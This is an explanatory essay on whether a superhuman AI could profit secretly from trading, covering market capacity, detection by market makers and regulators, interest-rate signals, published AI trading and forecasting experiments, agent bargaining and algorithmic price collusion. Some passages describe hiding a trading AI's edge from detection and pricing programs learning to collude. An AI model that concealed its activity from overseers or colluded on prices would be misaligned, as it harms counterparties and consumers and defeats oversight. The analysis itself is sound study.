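With a 1% edge, the most profitable order is about $11 million, and at $25 million the trader makes no profit. Traders call this limit capacity, meaning how much money a strategy can use before its own trades remove the profit. An owner with $10 billion would have to find hundreds of similar trades to use it all.

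The last column shows that doubling an AI's edge multiplies its best possible profit by eight, because it earns more on each dollar and can also use more dollars. The rule becomes unreliable for orders as large as $44 million, which is almost half of the day's trading. An AI that could also watch every market in the world would have many more trades to choose from. So capacity still allows very large profits, but it prevents a small account from doubling every few weeks until it owns everything.

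### Trading compared with selling access

Jane Street, one of the world's largest trading firms, told its lenders that it took in about $20.5 billion from trading in 2024, and it made more than $17 billion in the first half of 2025. An account that started with $1 million and grew by 2% a day would be making money at Jane Street's 2024 rate after about 20 months, unless it first became too large to keep earning that return.

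Anthropic, which mostly sells access to its models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. It made an operating loss, whereas well over half of Jane Street's revenue is usually profit. Trading was therefore still more profitable, but selling access brought in more revenue than even the most successful trading firm had a year or two earlier, and that revenue was growing faster.

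Owners also care about what their company is worth. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it listed, because they expect its sales to keep growing. A secret trading operation that earned a steady $40 billion a year would take more than 37 years to earn that much. Mollick's comparison was probably right for a small lab with few customers. It is much weaker for a company that can already sell its AI worldwide, although such a company could also do some trading.

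### How long it takes to recognize skill

If an AI did start beating the market, outsiders might take a long time to be sure of it. A fund's returns take about (2 ÷ Sharpe ratio)² years to reach the usual threshold of two standard errors. That is four years for a fund with a good ratio of 1, and three months for one with an extraordinary ratio of 4.

But a fund with no skill has about a 2.3% chance of passing the test by luck. Among 10,000 such funds, about 230 would pass, and all of them would look skilled to somebody who saw only the winners. To expect no more than one lucky fund among the 10,000, an observer would have to require about 3.7 standard errors. A fund with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would take almost 14 years to reach that threshold, and a fund with a ratio of 4 would take about ten months.

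An AI that earned 2% on an average day, with typical swings of 2% around that average, would have a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 16. It would pass even the stricter test in under three weeks. Anyone who could see the account would therefore recognize superhuman trading almost immediately, but the profits of a system merely better than the best human traders could look like luck for years.

Very high Sharpe ratios can also mislead. A fund that sells insurance against market crashes earns a small, steady income until a crash comes, and may show such a ratio right up to the day it fails. The ratio is a reliable guide only if past swings are a fair sample of future ones.

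### What other traders and regulators could see

Most outsiders would never see an AI lab's trading account. Hedge funds report returns to their investors, but a lab that traded its own money would have no outside investors in the strategy to report to. A listed company would have to include large profits in its financial statements, but would not necessarily have to explain how it made them.

The people on the other side of the trades would know more. Market makers are firms that offer to buy and sell at any time and earn the small difference between the two prices. They routinely check how the price moves after each trade. If a market maker sells a share to a client and the price then rises, the client probably knew something the market maker didn't.

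A market maker can detect a client's advantage far sooner by checking how prices move after the client's trades than by waiting for yearly returns. Suppose a price typically moves 0.2% in either direction in the ten minutes after a trade, and on average moves 0.02% in the client's favour. The market maker then needs about (2 × 0.2 ÷ 0.02)² = 400 independent trades to detect the pattern, which an active client might provide in a morning. Mollick's first claim, that traders would notice before other people, is therefore quite plausible.

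But unusual profits wouldn't show that the trader was an AI, because inside information, a faster data connection or a new source of information would produce the same pattern. Many exchanges also hide who is trading, so a market maker might notice only that it was losing more than usual. It would then offer worse prices to everybody, and the AI's profits would fall. A careful owner could delay both detection and the worse prices by using several brokers, placing smaller orders and leaving some profitable trades alone.

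Regulators can see more of this trading. In the United States, the Consolidated Audit Trail links orders and trades in shares and options across exchanges to the brokers and accounts behind them. A regulator could use it to find an account that keeps buying just before good news, and might well open an investigation, because excellent forecasting looks a lot like insider trading. The public would probably not hear about the investigation for a long time. Large investment managers also have to publish their holdings of US shares every quarter, but they have up to 45 days after the quarter ends to do so. The lists leave out short sales (bets on falling prices made with borrowed shares) and anything the manager bought and sold within the quarter, but they include put options, which also gain value when prices fall.

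Trading profits would therefore be an early sign, but perhaps only a few dozen people would see them, and most of those people would have good commercial reasons not to mention them.

### Interest rates as an earlier sign

Interest rates are public, and in January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using real rates, meaning rates after inflation, to find out whether investors expect transformative AI. They argued that real rates would rise whether people expected AI to make them rich or to kill them. People who expect to be ten times richer in a decade have little reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have even less. With fewer people willing to lend, borrowers have to pay more.

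Economists often write the relationship like this:

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction

Impatience is how much people prefer having things now, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, each percentage point of growth adds a point to the real interest rate. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, gave this rule of thumb in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). He added that when heads of AI companies talk about growth of 5%, 10% or more, they are describing a world with real rates near 10%.

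In a later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) defined the event they were looking for as growth above 30% a year or human extinction. They then tested whether growth and interest rates move together. Using inflation-protected bonds, they found that higher real rates in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Surveys of inflation forecasts from 89 countries gave similar results. The evidence is limited because such bonds have existed for only a few decades and the long periods overlap, leaving far fewer independent observations than points on the charts.

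The link between transformative AI and higher interest rates is also open to dispute. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth from AI could include new goods as well as more of the old ones, and that people might want to save for the new goods. For example, someone who expects a treatment for ageing to go on sale in 2045 has a good reason to save for it.

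Chow and his co-authors revised their paper again in June 2026. According to Andrews and Farboodi, in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), the new version still finds that real rates rise with expected and actual growth across countries. But it sets out cases in which AI could raise growth expectations without raising rates. This could happen, for example, if people do not look far ahead, if they get used to a higher standard of living, or if the variety of goods increases. Greater uncertainty about the future could also lower rates by making people save more.

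### What rates have done

Real rates have risen a lot. Halperin said in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that the US 30-year real rate was 2.75% in March 2026, its highest in 20 to 25 years. The 10-year real rate had reached 2.91% by 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) shows that most of the rise in 10-year rates since late February came from real rates, not compensation for inflation.

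These levels are far below what a confident forecast of explosive growth would produce, but they do not rule out a smaller chance of it. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that the economy will grow by 30% a year for the next ten years, and otherwise expect 2%. With γ at 1, this raises the 10-year real rate by only about one percentage point, because money is worth least if everyone becomes rich, so investors mostly price bonds for the ordinary case. A 50% chance would raise the rate by more than six points. Halperin likewise concludes that markets do not predict a new industrial revolution "with any strong degree of confidence", and thinks one may still come in 20 years.

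Part of the rise might have come from companies borrowing to build data centres. Their competition for loans can push up rates even if no lender believes in superintelligence. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links the highest real borrowing costs in more than a decade to bond sales by governments and AI companies. Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* also attributes higher yields to technology companies' borrowing.

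Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames high long-term rates on government deficits rather than AI investment. Brooks argues that if AI investment had pushed rates up, they should have fallen in early November, when AI shares dropped on worries about new limits on data centres, but they barely moved. Three weeks earlier, however, Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, had reported that the 10-year rate fell 0.09 percentage points to 5.10% (before subtracting inflation) during an AI scare, despite two bad inflation reports. Because the two episodes had opposite results, they are weak evidence on whether AI investment raises long-term rates.

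Studies of many dates are more useful. Andrews and Farboodi looked at US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Rates on these bonds fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors took each release as a sign of faster growth. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

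Andrews and Farboodi's statistical evidence is good but not overwhelming. After they corrected for testing many bonds, the result for all releases was still significant over 15 trading days on each side of the release, but not over 30. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) found a similar result in their larger study of this decade, *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* They estimated that the long-run normal real rate has risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but that it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day windows around AI news. News about government budgets explained only about a fifth of the rise. Christensen and Rudebusch's study is only partly an independent test, because they took their AI dates from earlier work that includes Andrews and Farboodi's.

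Taken literally, the simplest model implies that each release made investors expect either 0.049 points less growth a year or a 0.098-point lower yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance. Over 30 releases, the fall in expected growth adds up to almost 1.5 points. Andrews and Farboodi find this surprisingly large and call the model's assumptions implausible. Halperin reads the pattern as a sign that the releases disappointed the market on average. But rates fell most after the releases that impressed forecasters, which fits badly with that reading.

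Investors could be optimistic about AI while rates fall for several other reasons. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, questions whether falling yields mean lower growth forecasts. In Andrews and Farboodi's summary of the argument, faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. However, the price of insurance against a US default did not clearly change around the releases, which is some evidence against this explanation.

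Another explanation depends on who owns AI. If the gains go mainly to rich households, and these save most of what they receive, they will have more money to lend and rates will fall. Workers who expect lower wages may also save more. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that rates fell around releases of closed models, which only their owners can run, and rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. This pattern would make sense if investors thought closed models would enrich fewer people, though it may have other causes. If the explanation is right, the interest-rate test is least reliable when AI concentrates wealth.

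A secret AI would not move interest rates at first, because investors cannot react to something they don't know about. But if its owner privately knew that very fast growth was coming, betting against long-term bonds would be an obvious trade. A 30-year inflation-protected bond that pays everything at the end loses about 58% of its value if the real rate rises from 2.75% to 5.75%. The government bond market is also enormous, so the size of the owner's bets would be less limited than with shares. Enough of these bets would push rates up and start to reveal the owner's secret.

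### Share prices and public results

Share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates. Chow and his co-authors point out that fast growth raises companies' future profits but also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them, so share prices could rise or fall. Human extinction would make shares worthless. Competition might also pass most of the benefit to customers. Halperin suggests that AI companies could then end up like Uber and Lyft, which earn money but far less than Google or Apple.

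A small example came in September 2026, when Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that OpenAI's new model Astra was artificial general intelligence. Roytburg reports that on the next trading day, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computers for AI, rose 15% and Nvidia's fell 2%. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear reaction in Nvidia's shares or the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, around the 30 releases they studied.

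Results that outsiders can check are much easier to interpret than trading profits. During 2026 AI systems proved famous open conjectures in mathematics and broke into well-defended test networks. Mathematicians can check whether a proof is correct without needing 14 years of data to rule out luck. Such results are also better evidence of what the AI can do, because nobody could produce them with an insider tip. They may be weaker evidence that the AI can make money, since a system that proves theorems might still be mediocre at predicting what other investors will do.

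These advances came before any publicly known case of what Mollick described, an unknown firm beating every other trader. The hedge fund Situational Awareness became known for its returns, but it made them by betting on companies that AI would enrich. Labs with impressive new models have mostly announced them and sold access, as OpenAI did with Astra, although Mollick expected a lab to avoid doing this. His defenders can reply that none of these models is superhuman in the sense he meant, or that a stronger one is already trading secretly. The first reply is reasonable as long as the models still have obvious gaps. In September, for example, Halperin spent three hours supervising one while it moved his playlists to Spotify. The second reply is harder to assess because almost nobody could tell whether a well-hidden trading AI existed.

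## Experiments in which AI models trade

Outsiders can't inspect a secret trading AI, but they can give a public model an imaginary account and watch how it trades. Researchers mostly do this in three ways. In a backtest, the model trades through old prices and news as if the future were unknown. In a live contest, it trades at current prices with simulated money. In a game with known answers, researchers give the model selected information, such as a newspaper page, and compare its bets with what the market did next.

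Backtests and games are prone to look-ahead, a flaw in which the model has information about what happened next. Its training data may cover the period, or the test itself may reveal later events. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) shows how easily a test can do this. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Many backtests match news to prices by date, so a headline published at 16:05 counts as news for a trade at that day's 16:00 closing price. Wang tested a simple rule of buying a share after good company news and betting against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.07% when Wang released each headline at its minute of publication and delayed the trade until the next morning's opening.

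Live contests avoid look-ahead because nobody yet knows how prices will move. But researchers cannot rerun a contest on the same trading days, and over a few weeks one lucky bet can decide the ranking.

### Trading on tomorrow's newspaper

Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026) uses a game in which players see the front page of the Wall Street Journal a day before publication, with any mention of market moves blacked out. They can bet on or against US shares and 30-year government bonds, with leverage if they want it. The game uses 15 front pages, one from each year from 2008 to 2022. Elm, an investment firm, first tried it on 120 adults with financial training. On average they broke even, and about one in six lost everything.

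In June 2026 Elm published the results for AI models. Each model started with an imaginary $1 million and played ten times. The last three rows show stronger versions, which Elm tested separately.

| Model | Bets in the right direction | Sharpe ratio per day | Average bet on shares, as a multiple of wealth | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.7% | 0.31 | 10.8 | $2.59 million |
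| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 0.21 | 6.9 | $1.47 million |
| Grok 4 Fast | 48.8% | 0.12 | 11.9 | $0.97 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.3% | 0.02 | 11.7 | $0.49 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.9% | 0.50 | 5.2 | $3.34 million |
| GPT-5, more reasoning | 62.6% | 0.34 | 6.1 | $2.76 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 0.16 | 14.6 | $0.53 million |

A Sharpe ratio of 0.31 per day is about 4.9 per year, which would be exceptional for a trader who didn't need to see the next day's newspaper. The sample is also small, with two bets on each of 15 days, and repeating the same 30 bets ten times adds little information. Guessing by coin toss would typically give a result within about 9 percentage points of 50%. Claude Sonnet's 60.7% could therefore easily be luck, and Claude Opus's 67.9% is only just outside the usual range.

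Elm had also invited five very successful professionals, including the founder of a large hedge fund and the head of trading at a big American bank. They judged the direction of markets about as well as Claude and ChatGPT, and finished with $2.3 million on average. Most of them sized their bets sensibly, but the models did not.

Elm had told the models to act like a wealthy, middle-aged investor with all their savings at stake. A trader who bets 12 times their wealth on shares loses 60% of it if the market moves 5% the wrong way, and the US market has moved by more than 5% on 23 days since 2000. Elm compared the bets with a standard rule:

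best volatility = Sharpe ratio ÷ risk aversion

Risk aversion is usually between 2 and 4 for an investor like this. With a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.3, savings should therefore swing by 7.5% to 15% a day. In the first round of tests, they swung by 19% to 39%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was right more often than wrong and gained an average of 8.3% a day, but its wealth typically swung by 53% a day. Long-run growth is roughly the average return minus half the square of the volatility, which here is 0.083 − 0.533² ÷ 2, or about −6% a day. Over fifteen days, that compounds to a loss of about 60%.

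All four companies' models knew Kelly's rule and applied it correctly to a coin-tossing game, but not to shares and bonds. When Elm told them to read its book on the subject, Gemini 2.5 Pro cut its average bet on shares to 3.3 times its wealth and finished with $1.30 million. An owner could limit the bets with a few lines of ordinary software, so oversized bets are probably less of an obstacle than the difficulty of predicting prices.

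### Whether the models remembered the dates

All 15 days came before the models' training ended, so their training data may include what markets did on those days. Elm told the models to use only general knowledge and reasoning, and monitored the written reasoning of every model except Grok for violations. This is a weak safeguard, because a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its answer.

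Wang tested models' memory directly by asking them, without giving them any data, how individual shares had moved during 20-day periods in 2022. Guesses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Elm also used, had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the real moves, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ranking. The correlation for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was 0.69, and it fell to 0.25 for periods after the model's training ended.

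But the models did not remember everything in Elm's game. Shares rose by 2.7% on the first of the 15 days, but Claude Sonnet bet on a fall in all ten rounds, with at least eight times its wealth. Wang also found that GPT-5.6 Luna forecast no better when it saw companies' real names, although it remembered the period. Still, the difference between 50% and 61% is only about three bets out of 30, so remembering a few days could explain it. Elm could settle this by repeating the game with front pages published after the models' training.

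### Returns that came from the market

Wang's benchmark covers the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market from January to 11 November 2026. Wang tested six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta in 91 runs. After every fifth trading day, the model received prices and recent headlines for 56 large US companies. It could hold shares in up to ten of them. It traded at the next market opening and paid realistic trading costs. In some runs, Wang hid all names and dates.

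None of the runs had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. In the median run, exposure to the market and to common investing styles, such as buying fast-growing companies, accounted for 78% of the return. The models lost less than the market in 2022, mainly because they kept more than half of their money in cash. In the runs without names, no model averaged more than 8.1% in 2026, while an index fund made 12.1% and a simple trend-following rule made 19.0%.

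Wang also replaced each share the models traded with a random one from the same industry on the same day. The models' real choices ranked at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th expected if they had no skill. Their timing was worse. They had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February 2020, 14% at the bottom in March, and 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

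Luck made a large difference. Two runs of the same model in the same period finished 5.2 percentage points apart on average when they differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of a run. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so a ranking based on one run per model is weak evidence of which model trades best.

The models tended to buy shares with good news, so Wang took the headlines away from two of them. Their returns changed by −0.3 points on average, with an interval from −3.4 to 2.7. They also did about as well, within the margin of error, with headlines about the wrong company. This is probably because prices had already reacted to the news by the time the models could trade.

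The benchmark is good evidence that a general-purpose model with public news and prices does not have a large edge in the shares of famous companies. A single run could easily miss a small edge, because the standard error of its alpha was about 7.2% a year. Wang also did not test the largest models or let the models search for information. The benchmark's results on risk differ from those of Elm's game. In a separate test, three models could borrow to hold positions worth twice their money, but none of them borrowed. How much risk models take seems to depend a lot on how researchers set up the test.

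### A portfolio that appeared to beat the market

Chen and Pu (2026), in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, got a much better result from a model that could search. Starting in April 2025, they asked a leading US chatbot every night to research each of about 1,000 large American companies on the web and rate its shares from −5 to 5. They recorded the ratings before the market opened, so the model could not know the outcome. An imaginary portfolio of the 20 highest-rated shares, updated each morning, gained about 50% by January 2026, while the index gained 26%. They report an alpha of 0.184% a day, or about 46% a year, and a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2.43.

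Their design rules out look-ahead, but the main estimate rests on 158 trading days. It is 2.46 standard errors above zero, which passes the usual test of statistical significance but not a strict one. The draft is also inconsistent, because its regression tables give higher figures for the same portfolio, an alpha of 0.334% a day and a Sharpe ratio of 3.23. The lower figures fit the 50% gain better, because the tables also give an average gain of 0.37% a day above the safe rate, which would have compounded to almost 80% in 158 days.

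The period was also unusually good for the shares the model held most often. Broadcom was in the portfolio on 63% of days and Nvidia on 61%, during a boom in AI shares. Chen and Pu subtracted the returns from the market and five common investment styles, but they did not adjust separately for the AI boom.

Chen and Pu's estimate of market risk also looks too low. They estimate that the portfolio moves only about 0.3 times as much as the market (a beta of 0.3), which is hard to believe for one full of chip and software companies. Timing could explain the low estimate, because they measured the portfolio from one opening to the next, whereas standard market return data run from close to close. If they used the standard data, the two series only partly overlap, which would make beta look smaller and alpha larger. If the true beta were 1.2, market risk alone would explain roughly half of the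 0.184%.

Trading costs would take some of the remaining profit. The model replaced 57% of its shares on an average day. Chen and Pu count only the gap between buying and selling prices, about 0.016%, and leave out the effect of the trader's own orders on prices. They don't say how much money the strategy could handle, but the square-root rule for price impact allows a rough estimate. At this turnover, the model holds a share for about 1.7 days, so each purchase earns about 0.32%. If the share typically moves 2% a day, the most profitable order is about 1.1% of a day's trading. That is $4 million for the median company in the index, and $114 million for a share with $10 billion of trading a day. Twenty such shares could absorb about $2 billion. This would make a good hedge fund, but it would not make its owner rich enough to dominate an economy.

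Wang's results and Chen and Pu's might both be right. Chen and Pu's model could search the web about 1,000 companies, so it may have found information that wasn't in the headlines about 56 famous companies that Wang used. Sampling error can't explain the gap between their results, because an alpha of 46% a year would have stood out clearly in even one of Wang's runs.

### Winners without an explanation

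*Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a live contest that began on 19 November 2025. Several models each started with $10,000 in simulated money and could search for news and trade US shares every hour. By 9 January, DeepSeek-V3 had gained 14.2%, while an index fund had gained about 4.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had gained 0.7% and GPT-5 had lost 1.0%, although both scored higher than DeepSeek-V3 on general tests of ability.

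Jiang and colleagues think GPT-5 and Claude mostly repeated the market consensus, sold after a shock and missed the recovery. They may be right about the trades, but this doesn't show that DeepSeek-V3 was more skilled, because the contest lasted only seven weeks and Wang's results suggest that a second run could have ranked the models differently.

*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two AI analysts, one for company news and one for the economy. From 11 March to 28 August 2026, its practice account ran without the analysts, on fixed backup rules that mostly bought ten shares that had recently risen. The account gained 34.5%, while the index fund gained 14.4%, but it took much more risk. At its worst it was 26.8% below its earlier peak, compared with 6.3% for the fund, and its Sharpe ratio was lower than the fund's.

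Jia and colleagues then replayed the period with and without the AI analysts. All three versions, including the one without AI, gained between 55.5% and 58.7%. A system described as an AI trader can therefore do very well for reasons unrelated to AI. The replay also beat the practice account by 25.8 percentage points over the same dates, partly because the account had a gap in its trading, so even a careful backtest can be far too optimistic.

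### Why good forecasts need not make money

AI has done much better at forecasting events than at trading. Metaculus poses forecasting questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and its Metaculus Cup is open to people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot led the summer contest and AI held five of the top ten places. When the contest ended in September, AI systems held the top two places (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026), the first time an AI had won.

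*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a separate Metaculus comparison in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots individually.

A trader needs more than an accurate forecast. Suppose an AI correctly predicts that Tesla will deliver 400,000 cars. If other investors also expect 400,000, the price already reflects it and the AI earns nothing. Even if they expect fewer, the share price may fall that morning for another reason. In Elm's game, the models had the next day's news in advance, and the best of them still got the direction wrong on almost a third of its bets.

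Prediction markets make the difference easy to measure, because the price of a contract that pays $1 if an event happens works like a probability. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows forecasters the market price for half of its questions. In July 2026 the institute concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events.

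However, an AI that forecasts as well as the best people may still not beat the market. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the price and none was significantly more accurate. The two that came closest were an AI system called Cassi and the median of the superforecasters. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, ForecastBench's own basic models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9 but earned no money.

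Fees mean that a trader needs even better forecasts to make a profit. If a contract costs 60 cents and the true chance is 63%, a buyer expects to gain 3 cents. On the exchange Kalshi, a trader who buys immediately pays a fee of 7% × price × (1 − price), which is about 1.7 cents here, or more than half of the expected gain. In *PredictionMarketBench*, Arora and Malpani (2026) tested a small, older OpenAI model on replays of four Kalshi events. It traded 2,077 contracts and lost 2.8% of its money, while a program that traded at random traded only 83 contracts and lost 0.1%. Four events are too few to judge the model's forecasts, but they show that trading often without an advantage over the market can be expensive.

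### What private systems might do

All these tests used models available to other people, and any pattern such a model finds is available to every subscriber. Elm quotes Matt Levine: "If ChatGPT knew what stocks would go up, it would be managing Renaissance." Renaissance is a very successful hedge fund. A private system could have a stronger model, data that nobody else has, or a news feed fast enough to let it trade before prices move. Wang treats an agent with its own data or tested signal as a different kind of system, which the benchmark's results do not cover. None of the tests used the strongest models available by December 2026.

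Forecasting gives some reason to expect private trading systems to be ahead of the ordinary models that researchers test. Companies build specialized forecasters by adding research tools and long sets of instructions to ordinary models. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that ordinary models are about six months behind these forecasters. If trading works similarly, tests of ordinary models will be somewhat out of date by the time they are published, though a six-month lag would not necessarily be enough to hide a superhuman trader.

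*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports claims of private success by two founders at a conference in June 2026. One told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The other claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed to have no market exposure. Alexander believes both founders but gives no account records.

Even if the Kalshi story is true, it doesn't prove skill. A gambler who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million, because fair bets leave the gambler with $35 on average. That is very unlikely for any one person, but prediction markets have a great many traders, and the stories told at conferences are mostly about winners. The account also doubled about every 13 days while it was too small for the market's capacity to limit it much. A record of what the same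 AI earned after reaching $2 million would be much better evidence.

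## Experiments in which AI agents bargain, sell and set prices for their owners

An AI agent (a model that takes actions, such as making offers, on someone's behalf) with a modest lead in ability could earn its owner more in ordinary business than on the stock market. It can make money on a used bicycle by out-bargaining just one buyer, whereas to make money by trading stocks it has to spot something that thousands of well-informed investors have missed.

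### An office market where agents did the haggling

The most realistic test so far of AI agents trading on people's behalf is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each $100 to spend. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted offers on the company's messaging system, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

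Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The participants did not know this. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

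The same people offered the same things in every copy, and Anthropic assigned the models at random, so it could estimate what the better model was worth. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals closed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
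| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

These differences are large, given that the median price was $12 and the average about $20. An Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same ruby for $35. In the real market the average person made about 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases, so better prices would be worth about $14 per person, all of it at the expense of colleagues. By contrast, both sides may gain from the extra deals, which would not otherwise have happened.

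People with Haiku, the weaker model, did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 was perfectly fair, and people with Opus gave 4.05. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results from all four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku one. The ranking is weaker evidence than the fairness scores, because even if 60% of people truly preferred their Opus results, a test with 28 people would detect that only about one time in seven.

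Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. Once Anthropic adjusted for this, the advantage shrank to about $1. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, which could easily be chance. Anthropic notes that this result is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's instructions affected how well their agents performed.

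The Opus agents served their users at other people's expense, but the stakes were small, the participants were colleagues, and some of them asked their agents to be nice. All the agents came from one company, and nobody had to pay for a better one. The price estimates may overstate Opus's bargaining skill, because they cover only completed deals and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

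### Stronger models do not always get better terms

The closest thing to a replication of Project Deal is *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu et al., 2025), in which AI agents bargained over consumer goods for imaginary customers. Buyers with weaker models paid roughly 2% more than buyers whose model was as strong as the seller's. In Project Deal the buyer's disadvantage was about 12% of the average price. Even a 2% disadvantage would cost a household that spends $30,000 a year through a weak agent about $600.

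*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found a different result in simulated negotiations between buyers and suppliers who each had private information. When there was more money to divide, GPT-5.2 as the buyer left more of it to the supplier than the smaller GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini did, so a company that paid extra for GPT-5.2 would have got a worse deal. The study attributes this to more capable models aiming for balanced outcomes rather than the best outcome for their own side.

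These results are compatible if how a model bargains depends on both its ability and the goals its developer trained it to pursue. In that case, tests of public models may understate what a private owner could achieve. A company could train its own agent purely to get good terms, which could remove its tendency to be fair without reducing its ability.

### How pricing programs learn to keep prices high

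An agent that sets prices can raise its owner's profit without out-bargaining anyone if competitors' agents keep their prices high too. Economists call it algorithmic collusion when pricing or trading programs keep prices or profits above the competitive level, with or without an agreement.

Emilio Calvano and three co-authors showed in 2020 that simple programs can learn to do this by trial and error. They used a method called Q-learning. Each program keeps a table that lists every situation it might face (here, the prices in the previous round) and an estimated long-run value for every price it could charge next. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries a random one. After each round it corrects the estimate for the price it chose:

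new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × (profit this round + d × best estimate for the next round)

Here a is how fast the program learns and d is how much weight it gives to the future. The formula contains no reference to competitors and no instruction to cooperate with them.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, later used almost the same market, which makes it easy to see why collusion pays. Two sellers each have a cost of $1 per unit. Customers buy from one of them or not at all:

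units sold = 100 × e^((2 − own price)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − own price)/0.25) + e^((2 − rival's price)/0.25) + 1]

The formula gives these profits per round:

| Prices | Profit of seller A | Profit of seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47, the competitive price | $22.3 | $22.3 |
| Both charge $1.92, as a monopolist would | $33.7 | $33.7 |
| A cuts its price to $1.66 while B stays at $1.92 | $41.2 | $20.1 |

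If the sellers met only once, A would undercut B and gain about $7. But they meet repeatedly. If B responds by dropping to $1.47, A can earn only $22.3 in the next round, about $11 less than before the cut. One round of punishment therefore makes the cut unprofitable, unless A cares little about the future. Calvano's programs learned a more gradual punishment, in which prices fell after a cut and took several rounds to recover. The programs usually captured between 70% and 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made. In the market above, that would be about $30 to $33 per round.

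Many economists doubted that this would happen outside a laboratory. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, and a clever competitor could exploit them once they had.

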